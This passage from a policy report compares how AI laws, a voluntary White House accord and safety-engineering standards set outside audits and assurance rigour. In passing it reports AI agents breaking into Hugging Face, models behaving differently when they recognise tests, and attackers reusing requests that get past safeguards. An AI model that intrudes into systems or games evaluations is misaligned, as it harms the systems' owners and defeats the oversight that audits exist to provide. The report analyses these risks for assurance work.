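Capability thus affects how the Act classifies a model but hardly affects how it classifies a system. A weak program that ranks candidates is in the same high-risk tier as one built on GPT-6 Astra. The Act refers to autonomy in more places. It defines an AI system partly as one that operates with some degree of autonomy. Human oversight of a high-risk system must be proportionate to the system's level of autonomy as well as its risk. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must weigh how far the system acts by itself and whether a person can override it. None of these provisions sets numbered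 levels, so no rule converts A4 into a legal category. The list of actions and approvals that an assessor draws up to find the autonomy level would still serve as evidence that the oversight is proportionate.

### Who checks a high-risk system

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. There are two main routes. Under internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. The other route involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

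| High-risk use | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider, if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications in full; otherwise a notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | The provider alone |
| Regulated products, such as many medical devices | The outside body that product law already requires, which also covers the AI requirements |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has officially recognised. Biometrics is the only listed area in which the Act can require a provider to use a notified body, and the provider can avoid this once suitable standards exist. If the police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

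The seven areas under internal control include some of the most serious uses on the list. Based on its own assessment, a company can sell the police a tool that helps estimate whether a suspect will reoffend, or sell a court a tool that helps a judge apply the law. The hiring assistant's vendor can also assess its own product, so the CE mark is the vendor's declaration that the assistant is compliant, not independent evidence that its rankings are fair.

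High-risk medical devices do go through an outside check, but product law requires it, not the risk tier. An AI product enters the high-risk tier only if product law already requires an outside body to inspect it. If legislators removed that requirement, the device would no longer fall under this part of the AI Act either.

The preamble to the Act justifies the choice on practical grounds. Because experienced product certifiers know more about physical safety than about the harms AI can do to people's rights, the preamble recommends limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". This is again the argument that auditors are scarce, and it supports delaying outside assessment rather than granting a permanent exemption. The legislators seem to have accepted this, because they gave the Commission power to extend the notified-body route to the other seven areas later.

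A notified body's assessment is fairly demanding. The body gets full access to the training and testing data where its task requires it. It can order more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. Once other means have failed, it can examine the trained model and its parameters. A certificate for a listed use lasts at most four years, and the body must audit the provider periodically. The body's access can approach what an AAL-3 auditor sees of a model, but it assesses whether one system meets a set of requirements, and the Act doesn't specify how confident it must be in its conclusion.

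National authorities can inspect products on the market even when the vendor has used internal control, and the amendment expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor. Breaching the high-risk duties can cost a large company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This gives the vendor a reason to take its self-assessment seriously. But a fine comes after the harm, and an authority may never examine a particular product. An employer that wants an independent assessment of the hiring assistant before using it will have to pay for one itself.

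### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, but lets the provider's own staff do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which the Commission published to help providers comply, is stricter but voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign it has to show by some other means that it meets its duties.

Signatories to its safety and security chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a systemic-risk model in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, another that has already gone through the process, or if they search early and still cannot find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must take the additional uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

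The second exception treats missing outside evidence as a reason for caution about the risk, which comes close to linking assurance and safeguards. A developer could abuse it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then reporting that it could not find one.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to its chain of thought and to a version with few safeguards. This resembles the access at AAL-1. The Code also requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and to protect confidential information, but it sets no assurance level. These requirements concern tests of a model, so an evaluator could meet them without learning whether the company follows its own procedures.

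### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ties outside review to the tier much more directly. It applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. A department first fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which returns one of four levels.

| Impact level | Likely effect of the decisions | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
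|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | Software may make it | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | Software may make it | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person must make it | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A person must make it | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

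The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it. The tier limits autonomy as well as setting the amount of review, because Levels III and IV rule out what the ExxonMobil scheme calls A4 for the final decision, however capable the software is. Under the EU's Act, by contrast, the hiring assistant could reject applicants by itself if the employer had adequate oversight.

A weakness of the scoring is that credit for safeguards can lower a system's level and reduce the checking it requires. The questionnaire's raw impact score is a percentage of the maximum, with Level II starting above 25%, Level III above 50% and Level IV above 75%. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available on a second set of questions about safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. A system with a raw score of 80% would drop to 68%, which moves it from Level IV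 to Level III. It would then need one expert reviewer instead of two and would no longer go to the Treasury Board.

The department answers the questions about its own safeguards, so its favourable answers reduce the review that might test them. Caputo and colleagues would lower the tier only after outsiders verify that the safeguards have reduced the risk, which seems the better order.

Peer review under the directive is also a loose requirement. The expert may come from a university, a nonprofit, another public body or a hired company. The directive sets the number of reviewers but not how long they spend or what they can examine. Two experts who read a description of a benefits system might give less assurance than one who reruns a thousand past cases. Still, peer review is an outside check that becomes stricter as the stakes rise, and most of the EU's high-risk tier has no such check.

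### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. With each new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

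These duties require disclosure, so a developer that used no outside evaluators would apparently comply by saying so. A predecessor, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act comes into force on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including the compute and revenue triggers. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The act also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state requires an independent audit, so a company whose very large training run brings it under the law still chooses how much outside assurance to get.

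Illinois's new AI safety statute requires an audit, a step that the other two avoided. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (Bramwell, 2026) introduces a column that says the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". That is fair if a profession needs licences and agreed standards. But METR and others have been doing parts of the work, so Illinois developers may be able to find competent people before they can find certified ones. The practical danger is that, without auditing standards, developers will go to whoever offers the easiest terms.

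### Federal checks and proposals

At the federal level, one check already depends on a model's capability. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for access to it for up to 30 days before even selected partners receive it. Developers take part voluntarily.

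The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This would only partly solve the problem, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the centres, leaving them less clearly independent of the government than of the companies.

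The order shows the need to consider what triggers a check separately from whether its results are public. A classified assessment might be very thorough and give officials high confidence, but the vendor of the hiring assistant, which uses the same model, would learn nothing from it.

A broader proposal in Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, not law. It has sections on transparency, whistleblowers, and audits and assessments by "independent verification organizations". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys the many proposals for outside assessment in the United States. It says outside assessors would probably reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company lacks, but warns that it is still notoriously hard to design an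 evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know. Legally requiring companies to hire an assessor doesn't make these evaluations easier to design.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments:

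- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the reports

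The accord creates no legal duties, although according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it.

Deadlines followed in December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a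 contract.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the third commitment, under which the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so suppose it intends to have staff read one in every hundred alerts about suspicious model behaviour, and they do. An auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even if one of the 99 unread alerts pointed to a break-in. The accord doesn't ask the auditor to examine whether the control is good enough.

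The four commitments also don't specify how deep the audit must go, so the auditor might spend two weeks on documents or two years inside the company. Because the text allows an "auditor or evaluator", pilots like those Apollo Research and Transluce began at OpenAI might count, despite their limits on access and publication.

### Whether any text fixes depth or access

Set side by side, these instruments differ more in whether they call for an outsider than in what the outsider must do.

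| Instrument | Is there an outside check? | What it fixes about the check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, seven listed areas | Not before sale | Nothing |
| AI Act, notified-body route | Yes | Access to data, and to the model as a last resort |
| Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Evaluators' qualifications and access to the model |
| Canada's directive | Yes, from Level II | Number and type of experts |
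| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if the developer chooses | Disclosure of how it uses third parties |
| White House accord | Yes, voluntarily | The subject: whether controls operate as intended |

Some of them therefore regulate access, but none in the table sets an assurance level (limited, reasonable or one of the four AALs) or requires the assessor to state one. An organisation that knows its legal tier still has to decide how much confidence it needs.

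Executives of audit firms have made a similar complaint about the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify who may carry out the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. One of her examples is a firm that reviews a developer's controls after helping to design them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent review of the assessors' own work.

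Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry rules would bring it business and could shut out newer competitors. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that audits technology companies, is open about the same interest, arguing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut". This interest is a reason to doubt the particular remedy, especially if it consists of credentials the firms already hold, but it does not weaken the observation about the accord, which anyone can check against two pages of text.

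Evaluators outside the accounting tradition have asked for similar things. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published eleven days before the accord. The signatories want evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with such companies, and whose pay never depends on their findings. They also want several evaluator organisations in each company, free to report where they disagree. Some evaluators would gain work from this too, but the conditions are stricter about independence than about credentials, and they would require evaluators to disclose what access they had. The accord's four commitments include none of these conditions.

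### The case for leaving it voluntary

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but concedes that it leaves questions unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation. According to Duball, Trump argues that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily and that developers have policed themselves well.

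Speed is probably a better argument. Six competing companies accepted outside scrutiny within weeks of a public alarm, while Congress remained deadlocked. Duball also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers an earlier congressional task force's legislative ideas "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. If a statute prescribed particular tests, they might also become obsolete, and companies would still have to run them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as only a start, and voluntary practice could show which kinds of audit work before any become compulsory.

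The claim about complexity is weak, because outsiders have gained access to these models, as AISI did with its Zero Energy network and METR did at Anthropic. The record of self-policing is mixed at best. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that nobody acted properly on those concerns. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the risk. Voluntary audits are also weakest where they matter most, because a company with something to hide can choose a lenient auditor or a narrow scope.

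Testing methods are still immature, which is a good reason to avoid writing particular tests into law but a much weaker reason to keep the terms of an audit secret. The signatories could publish each auditor's name, scope, access, fees and freedom to report without settling how best to test a model. Outsiders could then tell a serious investigation from a two-week reading of documents.

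## How engineering standards turn severity and control into required rigour

AI laws and pledges mostly don't specify how thoroughly a system must be checked, but safety engineers have used tables to make a similar decision for decades. An engineer rates how severe an accident could be and, in some industries, how far a person could still prevent it, then looks up the required level of rigour. Assigning a level doesn't justify confidence in the system until someone has done the required work and examined the results.

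### Defence: severity and software control

*MIL-STD-882E* is the US Department of Defense's safety standard for the systems it buys. For hardware, engineers grade a risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. They can't rely on probability for software, because past data do not show how often a particular software function will fail. The standard therefore combines severity with how much control the software has.

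| Severity | What an accident could cause |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs a day's work or more, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
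| Negligible | A lesser injury, minimal environmental damage, or a smaller loss |

The engineer then finds the software's control category and reads off a criticality index:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can reliably detect a problem and step in before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
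| 3. Redundant: a person or another system must complete each command, and independent backups cover every hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index sets a minimum amount of work, which the standard calls a "level of rigor":

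- Index 1: analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth
- Index 2: the same, without the code analysis
- Index 3: analyse only the requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth
- Index 4: run safety tests
- Index 5: no safety work beyond confirming that the software belongs here

Suppose a robotic arm that moves crates in a military depot could have either of two control designs. With both, the worst likely accident is a permanently damaged hand, which is Critical. In the first design, a worker must confirm every lift, and independent sensors and brakes cover each hazard. The software is in category 3, so its index is 3. In the second design, the arm lifts by itself and moves too fast for anything to stop it. The software is then in category 1 and its index is 1, so the developer must also analyse the detailed design and the code.

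If a falling crate could kill someone, the index would be 2 for the first design and 1 for the second. Giving a safety mechanism time to intervene would not reduce the required work in this column, because categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1. The design would have to reach category 3 before the required work decreased.

The categories do not correspond exactly to autonomy levels. Software that only displays a warning is in category 2 if the operator has to act on it immediately, although most autonomy scales would class it as advisory. An approval button is not enough to put software in category 3, because the standard also requires independent backups. The standard ranks procedures and training as the least effective way to reduce a risk, and advises against relying on them alone for Critical or Catastrophic hazards.

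If the developer skips the required work, the standard treats the missing evidence as a risk, even if nobody has found a fault. The programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or ask someone with the proper authority to accept the risk. Most of the AI policies and laws described so far have no comparable rule, although the EU's Code of Practice comes close by requiring developers without an outside evaluator to allow for the extra uncertainty.

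These grids come from the standard's 2012 text. The current version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), and programmes may use approved variants. One Air Force supplement labels the control categories A to E, so a reference to "category 2" may need to say which table it uses. Slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, describe a task to review and update the standard's requirements, so the grids may change.

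### Cars: whether the driver can recover

ISO 26262 is the car industry's voluntary standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard in each driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may be fatal). Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often the car is in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, describes how easily the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time.

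The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. A hazard rated QM needs only ordinary quality management. At the highest severity, S3, the grid reads:

| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
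| E4: high | B | C | D |

Adding the three digits gives the level for any cell in the grid, including those for S1 and S2: a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. This works because the grid is regular, not because one step of severity equals one step of exposure. A potentially fatal hazard can therefore be rated QM if the situation is rare and the driver can easily recover.

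*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, applies the standard to software that steers a car to keep it in its lane. In one scenario, a car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway when the software steers too weakly, and the car leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. The severity is S3 and the exposure is E4. If the driver is not paying attention, controllability is C3 and the hazard is rated D. If the driver is attentive, the hazard is rated B, which corresponds to C1 at this severity and exposure. Removing the driver's ability to intervene therefore raises the rating by two levels, even though severity and exposure stay the same.

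The study found the same jump for four of its five hazards:

| Hazard | Level 1, or Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, or Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering | B | D |
| Too much steering | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centring | B | D |
| Poor handover between driver and software | B | D |
| Interference with other vehicle systems | B | D |

Too much steering is rated D throughout, presumably because even an alert driver may have no time to correct a sudden swerve. For Levels 4 and 5, the handover rating applies only if the car lets a person take over.

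Level 2 appears in both columns. SAE International's definition of Level 2 assumes that the driver watches the road, but the analysts had reports of drivers who did not. They cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning. Other studies suggest that a driver's attention takes about 10 seconds to return to the road. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and 360 metres in 10 seconds. The analysts therefore gave the lower ratings only to Level 2 systems designed to keep the driver engaged, so an assessor would need to know more than the SAE level to choose between B and D.

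Ratings also depend on which part of the car engineers are assessing. An unintended sideways movement may get a lower rating as a braking hazard than as a steering hazard, because the driver can still steer when the brakes are at fault. A hazard's rating can also change with the type of malfunction and the level of automation, as Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) note in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a companion report on steering and brakes.

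Controllability is harder to apply when the car has no steering wheel. NHTSA's analysts found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for such cars, so they assumed the worst rating, C3, for Levels 4 and 5. This is cautious, but controllability then no longer distinguishes between designs at those levels. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid propose extending the concept instead. Their model treats driving as a task shared between person and machine, and they tried it on three driver assistance systems.

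### Aircraft: a letter and a list of objectives

In civil aviation, the severity of a failure sets the design assurance level (DAL) of the software that could cause it. The letters run the opposite way from those for cars, with A the strictest. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, then lists objectives that the developer must meet, such as showing that tests cover every requirement. The usual counts are:

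| Level | Failure severity | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The number of objectives is a poor measure of rigour. Moving from level B to level A adds only two, while moving from D to C adds 36. The count also does not reflect that, at the higher levels, someone other than the developer must check more of the work.

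The DAL has no separate scale for control, though the crew's ability to cope affects how severe a failure is considered to be. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical example. Cameras on the nose and wings photograph the runway after touchdown, and neural networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line so that the autopilot can correct its course. In one scenario a pilot can override the system, and in the other the aircraft lands without human help. The report, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assumes level A in both scenarios so that it can test its methods on a demanding case.

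### AI levels in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a separate scale for that role. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities:

| AI level | Relationship between the AI and the person |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, without supporting any decision |
| 1 | Assists a person who analyses information or makes decisions |
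| 2 | Works with a person and can decide or act under that person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Under the proportionality chapter of EASA's 2024 guidance for machine learning, the objectives a developer has to meet depend on both the AI level and the assurance level. The AI level affects which subjects the developer has to cover. EASA's slides from November 2025 mark some objectives "L1+" and others "L2+", meaning they apply from that level upwards. The assurance level affects how demanding the set of objectives is, because a more dangerous failure calls for more evidence.

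If the runway software only displayed the aircraft's position for a pilot to consult, it would be at AI Level 1. Its developer would have to show that the data and the trained model were sound and that the pilot could understand the display. If the software steered while the pilot supervised, it would be at Level 2, and the developer would also have to cover how pilot and software share the task, which the guidance calls human-AI teaming. If a failure at Level 2 were more severe than at Level 1, the assurance level would rise too. The AI level and the assurance level can also change independently, as in the two runway scenarios at level A.

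The defence and car tables combine severity and control into a single result, so less human control leads to more work of broadly the same kind. EASA keeps the two grades separate, so a change in the pilot's role can change the kind of evidence needed. EASA's approach seems better suited to AI agents, because a deployment that relies on approvals needs evidence about the people who approve, and removing the approvals changes what evidence is needed.

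EASA also proposes a test for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the organisation may not need to qualify the tool. If people rely on the output in safety work without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA adds that just placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

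None of this was binding by September 2026. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that learns from data and is meant to allow "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, with rules for particular parts of aviation.

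In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its guidance for a ten-week consultation. According to the agency, the draft adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards the domain-specific requirements. EASA's conference paper that month lists the 2025 proposal and the new draft among the agency's recent work, but it lists no adopted rule. A developer can use the guidance to prepare for approval, but meeting its objectives does not guarantee approval.

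### How much testing can prove

All these tables require more than testing at their upper levels. A calculation known as the rule of three shows why. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials. The chance that *n* trials produce no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

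The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the hiring assistant handles 3,000 test applications without a serious error, an assessor can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. One error raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the assessor would need roughly 4,700 applications to support the same bound.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attach illustrative failure rates to grades of assurance. The rule of three gives the number of clean trials each would take:

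| Assurance | Failure rate | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Modest | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Strong | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion |

The paper takes its strong grade from aviation, where no aircraft of a given type should suffer a catastrophic software failure during the whole fleet's working life. A fleet may make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is roughly one failure per billion hours. The paper suggests the exceptional grade for the risk that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, but calls all these allocations speculative.

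According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years, would give only about even odds of another billion hours without a failure. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century, and reaching the 95% confidence given by the rule of three would take three times as long.

The trials must also resemble real use, and the assessor must recognise every failure. This is hard for a general-purpose model because people keep finding new uses for it and attackers choose requests that are likely to work. If one in a million random requests gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who finds such a request can send it every time. The test record also stops being a reliable guide to real use if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

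Engineers still certify aircraft software because, besides testing it, they study the design until they have good reason to think it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if engineers are 95% confident that a system is free of faults, *n* hours of failure-free testing can support a prediction of about 10*n* more hours without failure. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin. Each year of safe flying then provides evidence for the next.

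Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this method fails at the first step for machine learning. Developers train a model on examples and can't understand its inner workings well enough to justify that initial confidence. Even if they could, the gradual build-up would be difficult for a popular chatbot. A new model may answer millions of people in its first week, whereas an aircraft type enters service a few machines at a time, and the model's next update may make its earlier record irrelevant.

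Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting less trust in the model and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can thoroughly check. For the hiring assistant, the technical block on rejection emails could be a small conventional program, which its developer could verify even if the model was unpredictable. The program would not judge whether the rejection was fair. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar limit in self-driving cars, where the surrounding system may itself need AI to detect other vehicles.

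### Where the tables stop fitting

The categories in these tables reflect physical accidents. Applied unchanged, the *MIL-STD-882E* grid would put the hiring assistant in control category 5, because it controls no dangerous hardware and gives nobody safety information. Its index would be 5, so its vendor would have no safety analysis to do. The EU puts the same product in its high-risk tier because it could harm people's rights.

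New severity categories could fix this, for example by treating the wrongful rejection of thousands of applicants as Critical. It is harder to say what a general-purpose model is for. Engineers start from an intended function, such as keeping a car in its lane, and list the ways it could go wrong, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use. EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". A vendor could describe that domain for a hiring assistant, but a model developer could hardly describe it for everything the model might help with.

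A related difficulty arises in the FAA-sponsored work, where Paul and colleagues base their safety arguments on three properties. Intent means that the specification captures what the system should do, Correctness means that the finished system meets the specification, and Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm. The model inside the hiring assistant can probably also write software and discuss chemistry. Almost everything it can do lies outside the vendor's requirements, so Innocuity would be the hardest property to show.

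### Extending the methods to machine learning

People adapting these standards accept much of this criticism. Paul and colleagues write that existing certification standards may not be adequate for machine learning, and that studying a model in isolation is not enough. They connect evidence about the training data and the network's accuracy to the hazards of the whole aircraft. Because the network may behave unpredictably, they also write requirements for the surrounding system, including one for the flight management system that uses the network's output. An earlier version of their argument covered a level D system, whose failure would have only minor consequences, so the runway case is a much harder test.

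EASA proposes "learning assurance", in which engineers can check the training process. A developer would have to show that the data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that the trained model handles cases that were not in its training data. These checks can expose common causes of failure, such as too few photographs of wet runways in a landing system's training data, but they don't show how the network reaches each answer.

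Others have changed how engineers look for hazards. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, engineers examine every command in a system and ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, too early or too late. They can find accidents in which every component works as designed. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a US defence webinar, fits the method into the *MIL-STD-882E* process. Bloomfield and Rushby report that other researchers applied it to a system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found new hazards in both. Someone analysing the hiring assistant could ask what happens if it sends a rejection before the recruiter has seen a late document, or never sends an invitation.

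The disagreement is partly about how much credit an assessor should give the model. Bloomfield and Rushby would give it little and rely on the guards around it, while EASA, like Paul and colleagues, hopes to justify some credit with evidence about how the model was trained. The two approaches can be combined, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between them. The aviation examples, however, concern narrow systems with a stated function and known operating conditions. Paul and colleagues studied only neural networks trained on labelled examples, in a hypothetical system. They say their method needs more work before it is practical across different levels of danger and autonomy.

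For now, the methods carry over better to a deployment like the hiring assistant than to the general-purpose model inside it. The vendor can state what the assistant is for, list its actions and test it on a few thousand job applications. The model's developer could not use the same tests to show that the model will almost never help someone make a weapon. *MIL-STD-882E*'s treatment of missing evidence could still apply to both, because people can record a risk when the required work is missing without understanding how the model works.

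## Methods for combining the classifications into an assurance requirement

The employer has graded the hiring assistant C4 for capability and A2 for autonomy, and EU law puts it in the high-risk tier. Someone still has to decide how much assurance to get based on these classifications. People have used or proposed five kinds of mapping for decisions like this.

| Method | Rule | What its users must decide first |
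|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk table | Find the entry that fits the system and read off the requirement | An entry for every combination |
| Highest-demand rule | Let the strictest scale decide | What each grade demands by itself |
| Ceiling rule | Let the grade on one scale limit the grade on another | Which scale limits which, and where |
| Weighted score | Turn the grades into numbers, combine them and compare the result with cut-offs | The numbers, weights and cut-offs |
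| Expected loss | Buy more assurance while it prevents more loss than it costs | Probabilities, losses and detection rates |

### Crosswalk tables

Stanford Law School's *AI Classification* is a one-page table that matches an AI system's features to a permit requirement and a level of compliance with a set of life-cycle principles. Its first version dates from 2012.

| Level | Features | Permit | Compliance level |
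|---|---|---|---|
| A | Responds to requests using internal data | None | Low/Elevated |
| B | Also uses external data, such as the internet | Optional | Elevated |
| C | Also works with minimal human intervention | Optional/Mandatory | Elevated/High |
| D | Also has long-term autonomy, copies and improves itself, imitates human action and exceeds human intelligence | Mandatory | High |

If the hiring assistant uses only the applications and the employer's own records, it is at level A. Searching for candidates online would move it to level B. If the employer then let it reject applicants with little human involvement, it would reach level C, where the permit is "Optional/Mandatory", so the employer still wouldn't know whether it needed a permit. An assistant that rejected applicants using only internal data would not fit any row, because level C also assumes external data. Level D combines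 several features that could arrive years apart. The table gives no reasons for its entries, so it is hard to extend to cases its creators did not foresee.

A better crosswalk can avoid most of these faults. The defence grid for severity and software control, for example, is a crosswalk with one unambiguous entry for every combination. A vendor can read such a table before building anything, and two assessors who agree on the grades will reach the same requirement. If they think an entry is wrong, they can dispute it without revisiting the whole scheme.

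The main drawback is the number of combinations. Five capability levels, five autonomy levels and four risk tiers make 100, and somebody has to justify each one. Adding a three-step scale for reversibility would make 300. People who build crosswalks therefore tend to bundle features into a few rows, as Stanford did, and systems with an unusual mix of features then do not fit properly in any row.

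### The highest-demand rule

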